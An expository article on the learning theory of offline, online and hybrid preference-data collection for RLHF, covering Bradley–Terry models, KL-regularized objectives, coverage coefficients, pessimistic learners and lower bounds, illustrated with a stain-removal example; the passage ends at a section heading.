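# Offline, Online and Hybrid Collection of Preference Data: What Can Be Proved About the Difference

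## Preference data, three ways to collect it, and what a separation is

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that works from comparisons rather than scores. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and an algorithm infers from many such choices what people want. Developers of large language models use this approach and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sometimes another AI model picks the better answer, and the theory treats both kinds of labeller alike.

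Comparisons take money and time to collect, so a developer has to decide when to collect them. In offline collection, the developer gathers one set, trains on it and stops. In online collection, the developer asks for new comparisons while the model trains. Hybrid collection starts from a stored set and adds to it. In experiments, collecting more comparisons during training tends to work better. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites eight studies in which methods that keep sampling and labelling fresh responses beat their offline counterparts. An experiment cannot settle whether the stored data were inadequate for any algorithm or a better algorithm would have got more out of them. A theorem can, and researchers have proved many. Several of these theorems use the same words for different things, so the definitions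 need care.

### The setting, with one prompt and three responses

The theory simplifies a language model by treating its whole response y to a prompt x as a single choice from a very large set. Prompts come from a fixed distribution. A policy π gives each response a probability π(y | x). Learning starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after ordinary supervised training. Each response also has a reward r(x, y), a number for how much people like it, which nobody observes directly.

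The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, connects the hidden reward to the labels. It holds that a labeller prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response y₁ recommends a hot machine wash, which would ruin the jumper, and has reward 0. Response y₂ says to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water (reward 1). Response y₃ adds a mild cleaner, with a warning to test it on a hidden seam first (reward 2). Labellers prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability σ(1) = 0.73, y₃ to y₂ with the same probability, and y₃ to y₁ with probability σ(2) = 0.88. They therefore choose the worst response over the best about 12 times in 100, so a single label carries little information.

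The probabilities in this model depend only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to all three rewards leaves every probability the same, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward is identifiable only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt. The model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Some researchers drop the model for that reason, but most theorems that compare ways of collecting data assume it.

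The learner's goal is a policy with a high value

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. The weight β > 0 sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a policy that chases reward alone tends to collapse onto a few responses and to exploit errors in whatever estimate of the reward it has. The best policy has a closed form:

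π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Let π_ref produce y₃ only once in a hundred tries, and let β = 0.5:

| Response | Reward | π_ref | π* | π*/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ (hot wash) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 0.21 |
| y₂ (blot and rinse) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.776 | 1.58 |
| y₃ (blot, rinse, test a cleaner) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.117 | 11.7 |

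A smaller β lets the best policy move further from π_ref. At β = 0.25 it gives y₃ more than half of the probability. Solving the formula for the reward shows that r(y) equals β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

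Three measures of success recur. The suboptimality of a policy is J(π*) − J(π). In the example, J(π*) = 0.77 and J(π_ref) = 0.51, so the reference policy has a suboptimality of 0.26. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that guarantees, with high probability, a suboptimality below some target ε. Regret, which is used in online learning, is the total suboptimality of the policies the learner used over all rounds, so 1,000 rounds with π_ref give a regret of 260. A regret bound often yields a sample complexity too. If regret after T rounds is at most c√T, the average suboptimality of the T policies is at most c/√T, which falls to ε after about c²/ε² rounds. A sample complexity bound doesn't guarantee low regret, because a learner can find an excellent policy with few comparisons while giving terrible responses during learning.

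### Who picks the responses, and when the labels come

In offline collection, whoever builds the dataset picks the pairs, often by drawing both responses from π_ref, and labellers label them all before learning begins. The learner picks no pairs, and no label can affect which pair comes next.

Online collection runs in rounds. In each round of the protocol in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), the learner receives a prompt, the current policy produces two responses, a labeller compares them, and the learner computes a new policy from all the data so far. On-policy collection draws both responses from the current policy without added exploration. In deliberate exploration, the learner may instead seek out pairs whose outcome is uncertain. A common method is optimism, where the learner favours the policy whose value could be highest given the data so far.

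Real systems refresh in batches, because updating a large model after every label would be impractical. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), training paused whenever human labels fell behind a preset schedule, then resumed with a retrained reward model. The fresh labels mattered for summarization but made little difference on simpler style tasks. Theorists acknowledge that such methods fit the textbook definition of "online" only loosely. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, call their method "batched on-policy" and admit in a footnote to an "abuse of terminology", since the method also uses responses from a stronger teacher model. Kim and colleagues call such methods "only partially online".

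*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard model of hybrid collection. The learner starts with a stored dataset of comparisons and then runs T rounds. In each round it updates a pair of policies on all the data so far, including the stored comparisons, draws m prompts, takes one response from each policy for each prompt, and sends the m pairs to labellers. The model follows industrial practice. The paper cites teams that collect new labels about once a week, as well as Meta's Llama 2 project, which began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and never dropped them.

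### Two meanings of "online"

Chen and colleagues call RLHF online when the learner can collect additional preference data as it goes. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the word in the same sense, for algorithms that can query the labeller further during training.

Other papers use "online" in a weaker sense. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with "online" reinforcement learning methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). These methods fit a reward model to a stored set of comparisons, then use it to score new responses generated by the policy. No labeller sees the new responses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise uses "online" for training on samples from the current model and "offline" for training on fixed samples.

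The two meanings are very different. If no stored comparison involves y₃, a policy can generate y₃ any number of times without anyone learning whether people like it. The reward model will still score y₃, but that score is extrapolated from other responses.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, shows how easily the two are confused. It restates the theorem of Song and colleagues and explains it by exploration, on the grounds that online methods generate their own data and can therefore reach high-reward regions that the dataset missed. The proof relies on nearly the opposite argument. A bounded reward model and a KL penalty keep the policy near the reference policy, where the stored comparisons are informative, and exploration plays no part.

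The word "hybrid" also has more than one meaning. Song and colleagues use it for a method that combines stored comparisons with new unlabeled responses, while Xiong and colleagues use it for one that combines stored comparisons with new labels.

| | Who picks the compared responses | When labels arrive | Can labels steer later comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the dataset's builder | before learning | no |
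| New responses, old labels | the dataset's builder | before learning | no |
| Online | the learner | during learning | yes |
| Hybrid | the builder, then the learner | before and during | yes, for the added ones |

As far as information about preferences goes, the top two rows are the same. Below, "online collection" always means new labels.

### Coverage

Whether stored comparisons are enough depends on how well they cover the responses that matter, and there are two standard ways to measure that.

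One measure of coverage is a density ratio. If the stored responses came from a distribution μ, the coverage coefficient C of a policy π is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all responses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that C matters because an estimate with an average squared error of e on the data has an average squared error of at most C·e under π. For example, suppose a reward estimate is perfect on y₁ and y₂ and off by 1 on y₃. With μ = π_ref, its average squared error is 0.01 on the data and 0.117 under π*, which is 11.7 times as much.

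Single-policy coverage concerns only the policy the learner is competing with, and for π* the coefficient is 11.7. Global coverage must hold for every policy the learner might output. If that includes the policy that always answers y₃, the coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100. The learner can also compete with a policy that is not optimal. The policy that always answers y₂ has value 0.64 and a coefficient of only 1/0.49, about 2, and a learner that matches it halves the gap between π_ref and π*. Jiang and Xie stress that a guarantee can be useful even where the data do not cover the optimal policy.

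The density ratio treats every response as unrelated to every other, which is too gloomy when responses share features. Suppose the reward is linear, r(y) = ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩, where φ(y) lists d known features and θ is unknown. Since labels depend only on reward differences, what counts is how much the feature differences φ(y) − φ(y′) vary across the pairs. The matrix to look at is

M(μ) = average of (φ(y) − φ(y′))(φ(y) − φ(y′))ᵀ over pairs drawn from μ.

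The coverage coefficient is now the smallest C for which M(π*) is at most C times M(μ) in every direction. Kim and colleagues define it using the covariance of the features instead. For two independent draws, this covariance is half of M, so the coefficient is the same. They also show that the coefficient never exceeds the density ratio.

Song and colleagues use three responses with features that fit the jumper example: φ(y₁) = (1, 0), φ(y₂) = (½, ½) and φ(y₃) = (0, 1). Taking θ = (0, 2) gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2. All the feature differences point along (1, −1), so a comparison between y₁ and y₂ also gives information about y₃. The coefficient of π* against π_ref drops from 11.7 to 0.83. The reference policy spreads its responses along that direction slightly more than the best policy does, so poor coverage is no longer a problem. If each response has its own feature instead, nothing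 carries over between responses and the coefficient rises back to about 10.5.

A developer with a particular dataset can also ask how uncertain the gap between two given responses still is. Xiong and colleagues sum the matrices (φ(y) − φ(y′))(φ(y) − φ(y′))ᵀ over the comparisons in the dataset, add a small multiple of the identity, and use the inverse of the result to measure the length of the feature difference between the two responses. This length is the uncertainty. After 1,000 comparisons of pairs from π_ref, only about 20 of which involve y₃, the uncertainty for y₃ against y₁ is roughly 0.23 with separate features and 0.09 with shared ones. The smaller figure depends on the linear assumption, and it is wrong if people dislike y₃ for a reason that the features miss.

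### What it takes to prove a separation

An upper bound shows that a particular algorithm reaches ε with a given number of comparisons. A lower bound shows that no algorithm in some class can reach ε with fewer than a given number. A separation between two ways of collecting data needs an upper bound for one and a lower bound for the other. Two upper bounds are not enough, because one of them may be loose. If one theorem guarantees success online after 10,000 comparisons and another guarantees it offline after 100,000, the whole difference may come from a loose proof of the second.

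The jumper example without the shared features can show a complete separation. Suppose the learner knows that r(y₁) = 0 and r(y₂) = 1, and that r(y₃) is either 2 or −2, because the cleaner either works or damages the wool. In the good case the best policy gives y₃ a probability of 11.7%, and in the bad case almost none. A learner that cannot tell which case holds must pick one policy for both. The best compromise falls 0.038 short of the best policy in each case, and any other choice does worse in at least one, so no single policy meets a target of ε = 0.03 in both.

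In the lower bound, the learner has ten offline comparisons of pairs drawn from π_ref. The chance that y₃ appears in none of them is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. When that happens, the labels have the same distribution in both cases, so whatever the learner outputs misses the target in one of them. Any learner's failure probabilities in the two cases therefore add up to at least 82%, and in one case it fails at least 41% of the time.

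The upper bound comes from a learner that uses its ten comparisons to test y₃ against y₂. If the cleaner works, y₃ wins each comparison with probability 0.73, and otherwise with probability 0.05. The learner concludes that the cleaner works if y₃ wins at least four times, and that it doesn't otherwise. This rule is wrong less than 1% of the time.

So ten comparisons suffice for one learner and not for the other. But a stored dataset of ten y₃–y₂ pairs would have worked just as well as ten live questions, because the advantage came from the choice of responses and did not require labels to arrive during learning. Published separations also need careful reading, since the gain may come from the data, the training method or the freedom to explore.

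It also matters which quantity a theorem bounds. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a separation between ways of sampling pairs for DPO. With uniform sampling, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. With their samplers, one of which depends on the current policy, convergence is quadratic, which is far faster. Their main setting gives the learner the exact loss and its gradient, as if labels were unlimited, so the result is about the number of optimization steps and does not tell us how many comparisons are needed.

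The lower bound behind a claimed separation in the number of comparisons may hold for every algorithm or only for one family. Song and colleagues prove a negative result for DPO and a close relative, identity preference optimization (IPO). They show that when π_ref misses some response, a policy can fit the stored comparisons well and still have a value of minus infinity, and they conjecture the same for similar methods. The method that succeeds in their separation learns from the same stored labels, so a shortage of labels cannot explain DPO's failure. The lower bound of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, covers every method that uses only labelled pairs from the starting policy.

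Kim and colleagues' lower bound is worst-case. They choose an adversarial starting policy that almost never produces the responses the learner must learn about. They prove that some problem in the class is that hard, but not that a given developer faces one. Upper bounds can be more specific to the dataset. Xiong and colleagues study a pessimistic learner, which picks the policy with the best guaranteed value. They bound its suboptimality by a multiple of the uncertainty that the stored comparisons leave about the competing policy's features, and a developer can estimate that uncertainty from the dataset. The check is even easier in the miniature case, where 18% of the ten-comparison datasets contain y₃ and anyone who holds one of these can see that the lower bound's bad event did not occur.

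## When a fixed set of comparisons is enough

A stored dataset is enough when the reward estimated from it has only small errors wherever the learned policy puts its probability. Proofs of this kind first fit a reward to the comparisons, then bound its error on the data, and finally use that bound to limit the error under the policy. The first two steps are much the same in every paper. The theorems differ in the last step, which relies on assumptions about coverage.

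### From labels to a guarantee

The learner begins with a class of N candidate reward functions and picks the one that makes the observed labels most likely. In symbols, the estimate r̂ maximizes

Σᵢ ln σ(r(yᵢ⁺) − r(yᵢ⁻)),

where yᵢ⁺ won the i-th comparison and yᵢ⁻ lost it. This is maximum likelihood estimation. The theorems assume that the true reward is one of the candidates, since otherwise unlimited data would lead only to the least wrong candidate.

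Let e(y) = r(y) − r̂(y) be the error. Labels depend only on reward differences, so more data shrinks the error in differences. Song and colleagues use a standard bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

v = average of (e(y) − e(y′))² over pairs from the data distribution ≤ c · κ² · ln(N/δ) / n.

Here c is a constant, and κ grows as the logistic curve flattens. Since σ(5) = 0.993 and σ(6) = 0.998, telling a reward gap of 5 from a gap of 6 takes many labels. The number of candidates N matters only through its logarithm. With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, ln(N/δ) is 18.4. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) shows that for the infinite class of linear rewards, the number of features d replaces ln N, up to a logarithmic factor.

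Now let π̂ be the policy that maximizes estimated reward minus the KL penalty. Under r̂ it scores at least as well as π*, by construction, and the KL penalty of each policy is the same whichever reward we use. Song and colleagues conclude that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (average of e under π*) − (average of e under π̂).

So the learner can lose in only two ways, by underrating the best policy's responses or by overrating its own. The right-hand side is the average of e(y) − e(y′) with y from π* and y′ from π̂. An average never exceeds the root mean square, and moving from these pairs to the pairs in the data multiplies the mean square by at most C(π*) · C(π̂), the two density-ratio coefficients. Hence

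J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √( C(π*) · C(π̂) · v ).

If both coefficients are at most C, the loss is at most C√v. Since v falls like 1/n, reaching a suboptimality of ε takes on the order of C² · ln(N/δ)/ε² comparisons.

### Greedy learners and rare responses

C(π̂) is the difficult term because π̂ isn't known until the labels are collected. A greedy learner, which treats r̂ as correct, therefore needs global coverage for any guarantee made before then.

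Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study linear rewards with no KL penalty. On the kind of pairs that appear in the data, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks at the rate √(d/n). But in some problems the greedy policy, which answers each prompt with the top-rated response, falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic version of the same estimator comes within order √(d/n) of the best policy, and no better order is possible.

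A small example shows how the loss can fail to shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose nearly all n comparisons are between y₁ and y₂, with rewards 0 and 1. On average, one comparison per dataset is between y₂ and another option, y₄, whose true reward is 0. In at least 37% of datasets y₄ appears exactly once, and it wins that comparison with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. Including datasets where it appears twice and wins both times, y₄ wins every comparison it appears in for at least 11% of datasets. Its estimated reward then goes to the top of the allowed range, so the greedy learner picks it and the loss is 1. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.11 however large n is, because y₄'s share of the comparisons shrinks as n grows. The estimate's average error on the data is still small, because the pair it gets wrong makes up only about one in n comparisons.

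A pessimistic learner avoids this problem. It keeps every candidate reward that fits the labels nearly as well as r̂, scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these candidates gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. Because y₄ has been compared only once, some candidates still give it a low reward. The many comparisons between y₁ and y₂ rule out a low reward for y₂, so the learner answers y₂.

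Zhan and colleagues extend the idea from linear rewards to general classes. Their algorithm keeps the candidates whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the maximum, and it returns

π̂ = the policy that maximizes, over policies, the minimum over kept candidates of (average reward under π − average reward under a baseline).

The minimum needs the baseline because two candidates that differ by a constant fit the labels equally well, so the least favourable one would otherwise be a copy with the constant lowered. With the baseline, the algorithm can compete with any target policy that the data cover, using a number of comparisons polynomial in the relevant quantities.

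Only the target needs coverage, and the reason fits on one line. If the true reward is among the kept candidates, then, measuring values against the baseline,

true value of π̂ ≥ worst case of π̂ ≥ worst case of π ≥ true value of π − C_R(π) · √v,

where v now bounds the data error of every kept candidate. The coverage of π̂ never enters. Had the data covered π̂ badly enough to matter, its worst case would have been low and the learner would have chosen something else.

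*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines the coefficient C_R using the error e of each candidate reward in the class. Each error gives a ratio: the average of e(y) − e(y′), with y from the target policy and y′ from the baseline, divided by the root mean square of e(y) − e(y′) on the data. C_R is the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative. It compares the harm an error does to the target with how detectable the error is in the data. If the baseline is the distribution of one side of the data pairs, C_R is at most the square root of the density ratio C. The bound on the number of comparisons then grows with C, while the greedy learner's bound grows with C².

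### A best response that no comparison contains

C_R depends only on errors that some candidate reward could make, so it can be small even when the density ratio is infinite. Example 6.1 of Song and colleagues shows this. The three responses have the same features as in the jumper example, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), but the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains only y₁ and y₂. The paper prints the reward weights as (10, 1), which would make y₁ the best response, but its conclusion needs (1, 10). With those weights the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so the best response is y₃, which is missing from the dataset.

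The labels identify it anyway. The step from y₂ to y₃ changes the features by exactly as much as the step from y₁ to y₂:

φ(y₃) − φ(y₂) = φ(y₂) − φ(y₁) = (−½, ½).

A linear reward must therefore satisfy r(y₃) − r(y₂) = r(y₂) − r(y₁), and comparisons of y₁ with y₂ estimate the right-hand side. Any error in that estimate doubles in the estimated gap between y₃ and y₁. If both responses in each data pair are drawn independently, with equal probability, from y₁ and y₂, the policy that always answers y₃ has C_R of about 2.1, with the data's mix as the baseline. Its density ratio is infinite because y₃ never appears in the data.

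Learning which response is best takes few labels, because only the sign of the gap matters. Labellers prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability σ(4.5) = 0.989, so a majority vote over five comparisons gets the sign wrong less than once in 50,000 times. With β = 1, the resulting policy raises the probability of y₃ from 33% to 98.9% and makes both responses in the dataset less likely, even though y₂ usually won. Practitioners had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and this example shows that doing so can be correct.

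Two simulations tested when a fixed set of comparisons is enough. In the first, each of 100 responses had 16 features, and the 10,000 labelled pairs came from 50 responses that spanned the whole feature space. DPO and a method that first fits a reward model both raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among the 50. In the second, each of 500 responses was its own feature, and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though the data gave no information about their rewards.

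As before, the conclusion depends on the linear assumption. If the feature is length, people who prefer a medium answer to a short one may not prefer a long one to a medium one, and more comparisons of short and medium answers will never reveal this.

### Penalties in place of pessimism

Searching over every candidate reward for every policy is computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in general for their planning step, though they describe a relaxation that can be run. Song and colleagues call the method intractable for language models. Penalizing the policy instead takes less computation.

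Let A(π) be the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. It never exceeds the largest ratio. For the best policy in the jumper example, A is 2.6 and the largest ratio is 11.7. If the data come from π_ref, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error in a policy's estimated reward to √(A(π) · v), once we remove the constant that labels cannot identify. For any λ > 0, this limit is at most λA(π) + v/(4λ). Estimated reward minus λA(π) is therefore a pessimistic value, apart from the small fixed term v/(4λ). A learner that maximizes it gets a policy whose true reward is at most 2λA(π) + v/(2λ) below that of any competitor π, or 2√(A(π) · v) with the best λ. As with full pessimism, the bound depends only on the competitor's coverage, and the learner never has to search over rewards. But the best λ depends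 on how well the data cover a competitor the developer may not have in mind yet. Chi-squared preference optimization, introduced by Huang and colleagues, adds this kind of penalty to a DPO-style objective.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that regularizing the policy during training, as developers already do, is one way to introduce pessimism. Song and colleagues conjecture that the ordinary KL penalty is too weak to give a meaningful guarantee when the data cover only the best policy. If a policy moves 10% of its probability onto a response that π_ref produces once in a million tries, the density ratio there is 100,000 and A is about 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 1.06. A learner that overrates that response could therefore act on the mistake and incur only a small penalty.

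There is a limit to how far it can go, though. By the closed form for the best policy, with r̂ in place of r,

π̂(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r̂(y)/β) under π_ref. If every estimated reward lies between −B and B, the numerator and Z both lie between e^(−B/β) and e^(B/β). The ratio therefore lies between e^(−2B/β) and e^(2B/β). Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, states this for any response space. The same holds for π*, if the true reward obeys the same bound.

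Data from π_ref then automatically give global coverage over all the policies that matter, so a greedy learner needs no pessimism. But the guarantee includes the factor e^(2B/β). With B = 1, this factor is about 7 for β = 1, about 5 × 10⁸ for β = 0.1, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for β = 0.05, the value Song and colleagues used in their language-model experiments. These are worst cases. In the jumper example, the rewards span 2 and β is 0.5, so the bound is e⁴, or about 55, while the true largest ratio is 11.7. A guarantee still has to use the worst case unless someone measures the actual ratio.

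The formula also defines what "best" means. If π_ref gives a response zero probability, so do π* and every policy the learner considers. A learner can therefore match π* exactly and still never produce an answer that people would have liked far more.

### Why the KL penalty speeds up learning

The bound √(C(π*) · C(π̂) · v) is proportional to the size of the reward error, but with a KL penalty the loss itself is proportional to the square of the error once the error is small. The objective J is smooth and has a single peak at π*, so a small step away from the peak lowers J very little. Kang gives the exact relation, J(π*) − J(π̂) = β · KL(π̂‖π*).

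In the jumper example with β = 0.5, a learner that overrates y₃ by 0.5 loses 0.041, while one that overrates it by 0.25 loses 0.008, about a fifth as much. Without the penalty, the policy picks the top-rated response, so a small error causes either no loss or a loss equal to the whole gap between two responses.

Since v falls like 1/n, a loss proportional to v needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε². Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove this for the greedy learner. For rewards between 0 and 1 under the Bradley–Terry model, their theorem gives a suboptimality of at most ε with probability 1 − δ whenever

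n ≥ (6/β) · e^(1 + 2/β) · C_ref · ln(N/δ) / ε.

C_ref measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from the reference policy, and equals 1 if the pairs were drawn from that policy. The paper defines C_ref using the empirical distribution of the dataset, which would make it infinite if the dataset missed any possible response. The proof uses the distribution the pairs were drawn from, which is the sensible way to read the definition.

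Wu and colleagues correctly describe this as single-policy coverage, but the policy covered is the reference policy, not the best one. Because the ratio between the two policies is bounded, data that cover the reference policy also cover the best one. The next table shows how much this weakens the guarantee.

| β | Largest ratio to π_ref, rewards in [−1, 1] | Factor (6/β) · e^(1 + 2/β) in the theorem, rewards in [0, 1] |
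|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 7.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |

With a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and data from π_ref, the theorem's guarantee requires about 220,000 comparisons at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it requires more than 10¹⁴, which is too many to collect.

The proof inverts the logistic curve without squaring its slope, which makes the printed constant several times too small. But it also uses the factor e^(2/β) where e^(1/β) is enough, because only one of the two responses in each pair has to move from the learned policy to the reference policy. Fixing the constant and tightening the factor would not change the order in ε. At β = 0.1, using e^(1/β) reduces the requirement by a factor of about 22,000, but it is still too large to meet in practice.

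With the same factor e^(2/β), the older argument requires on the order of e^(2/β)/ε² comparisons, and the new one requires e^(2/β)/(βε). The new bound is smaller only when ε is below β, so it doesn't help a developer with a weak penalty (small β) and a loose target (large ε).

A pessimistic learner can also reach order 1/ε with data that cover only the best policy, a result Wu and colleagues credit to Zhao and colleagues (2025). The greedy method is simpler to compute, since the learner only has to fit one reward. In a second theorem, Wu and colleagues drop the Bradley–Terry model. The learner instead estimates the probability that one response beats another and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a KL-penalized contest. The order is still 1/ε, but the exponential becomes e^(8/β). At β = 1 the factor is about 95,000 instead of 120.

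### Finding only the top response

Recovering the whole policy π* means getting the probability of every response right, including the mediocre ones. A developer who uses the reward model to choose among sampled answers needs only the top one. Kang studies this easier target. The loss is the reward of the truly best response minus the reward of the response that r̂ ranks first. With data from π_ref, the expected loss after n comparisons is at most

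2 · D · N · e^(−cn),

where D is the largest possible gap between the best response and another one, and N now counts how many candidates it takes to represent the class to a fixed precision. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε is then of order log(1/ε). Going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.0001 only doubles the part of n that depends on ε, where a 1/ε bound would multiply n by 100.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, the class of rewards must be compact and each reward in it continuous, so that finitely many candidates represent the class well. Second, for every reward in the class and almost every prompt, the best response must beat all others by at least a fixed margin. Together these imply that any candidate with the wrong top response fits the labels worse than the true reward does, by at least a gap g. The learner then has to distinguish alternatives a fixed distance apart,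 and its chance of failing falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

How fast the bound shrinks depends on g, since c = g²/(128 · (ln 2 + 2B)²) for pairwise comparisons. With B = 1 and g = 0.05, it takes about 850,000 further comparisons to shrink the bound tenfold. Kang proves that g is positive but not how large it is, so the theorem shows that the bound shrinks exponentially but not at what rate.

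The margin condition is very restrictive because it applies to every reward in the class, not just the true one. For example, if the weights of a linear reward move in a straight line from (0, 2), where y₃ is best, to (2, 0), where y₁ is best, they pass through (1, 1), where all three responses tie and the margin is zero. So if the class is connected, meaning that one can get from any candidate to any other in small steps without leaving the class, the condition forces all candidates to agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is nontrivial only for classes that fall into separate pieces, such as a finite list.

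Kang's simulation, which has six responses and a linear reward, suggests that the fast rate may hold more widely. Over 200 repetitions with up to 1,000 comparisons each, an exponential curve fitted the decline in loss better than a 1/n curve, with an R² on the log scale of 0.875 against 0.656. Kang searched through candidate problems until one had a margin of 0.2 or more, and the true reward in the chosen problem has a margin of at least 0.27 at every prompt. Kang points out that the fitted class does not satisfy the condition, since it includes the reward that rates all responses equally. Perhaps a margin for the true reward alone is enough.

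Here too, the search for the best response covers only the support of π_ref. For a language model, that restriction formally excludes almost nothing, because the model gives almost every string some tiny probability. The margin must therefore hold across almost every string. But two answers that differ by a comma have nearly the same reward, and a uniform margin does not allow such a near-tie for the best response. Kang reads the condition as one about distinguishable candidate answers, which is reasonable, though someone must first group the strings into answers.

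### Long responses

So far we have treated a response as a single choice, but a long response is a sequence of choices, and its density ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. If the target policy is twice as likely as the data policy to make the right choice at each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole response is 2²⁰, about a million.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this multiplication is sometimes avoidable. In their setting the learner passes through H steps. At each one it sees a state and takes an action, which earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1. Labellers compare two complete sequences, and their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the total rewards. A pessimistic algorithm fits the per-step rewards to these comparisons and improves the policy step by step. Its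 suboptimality is of order

H² · √(C_step / n),

up to constants that depend on the preference model, as well as logarithmic and lower-order terms. C_step is the largest ratio, at any single step, between how often the target policy and the data reach a given state and action. If each of the 20 steps has only one state, C_step in the example above is 2.

Zhan and colleagues had proved lower bounds showing that learning from comparisons of whole sequences requires data that cover whole sequences. This is compatible with Ren and Xie's result, which assumes that the data come from a policy that picks each action from the current state alone. Suppose the data contain only the sequences (a, a) and (b, b). Every action appears at every step, but you cannot learn from comparing them how good (a, b) is, even if rewards add up across steps. If both sequences pass through the same state, a policy of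 the kind Ren and Xie assume would also produce (a, b).

The result needs three further assumptions. The first is that the total reward is a sum over steps. This fails for a proof or a program, where one bad step can ruin the whole. Ren and Xie prove that if the label records only whether every step succeeded, and the goal is also for every step to succeed, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H sequences, even with C_step at most 2. The second assumption is Bellman completeness, which means that the learner's class of value functions is closed under looking one step ahead. The third is that the preference model is fixed. Total rewards can differ by as much as H, and the logistic curve is nearly flat at large differences, so the hidden constants may grow quickly with length unless the scale of the rewards shrinks.

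The biggest obstacle to applying this result to language models is the state. What a model should write next can depend on everything before it, so the natural state is the prompt plus all the text so far. At the last step, the state and action together contain the entire response, so C_step equals the ratio for the whole response and the result gives no improvement. The result helps with a robot whose position and speed summarize its past. It would help with a language model only if some shorter summary of the text were enough to predict how good the rest of the response could be.

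## Why missing coverage defeats every offline method

Every guarantee for a fixed dataset assumes some form of coverage. Without it, no way of processing the labels can work. In the jumper example, ten comparisons usually missed the response that mattered, and the same argument works for a dataset of any size. Leaving out the KL penalty keeps the arithmetic simple, since a policy's value is then just its average reward.

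### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. The dataset contains n comparisons of a with b and none that involve c. Consider two possible worlds. Both a and b have reward 0 in each, but c has reward 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

The labels depend only on the rewards of a and b, which are the same in both worlds, so the dataset has the same distribution in both. Any learner therefore answers c with the same average probability p in each. In the first world the best policy always answers c, and the learner loses 1 − p. In the second world c is the worst response, and the learner loses p. The two losses add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. This bound holds for every n, so collecting more comparisons of a with b does not help.

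A learner that tosses a coin between a and c loses 1/2 in both worlds. A pessimistic learner never answers c, so it loses 1 in the first world and nothing in the second. The loss of 1 is consistent with the guarantees for pessimism, because no policy that the data cover does better.

A KL penalty weakens the bound but does not remove it. When β = 0.1 and the reference policy π_ref produces c 1% of the time, every learner still loses at least 0.34 in one of the two worlds if no comparison involves c. The problem disappears only when π_ref never produces c, because then the best policy never produces it either.

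The argument also requires both worlds to be consistent with what the learner knows. If the learner can assume a linear reward whose features relate c to a and b, comparisons of a with b may rule out one of the worlds. The argument also doesn't show that a single problem defeats every algorithm. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that a worst-case lower bound guarantees a bad problem for each algorithm, but that problem can differ between algorithms. For example, a learner that always answers c does perfectly well in the first world.

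### A response that appears rarely

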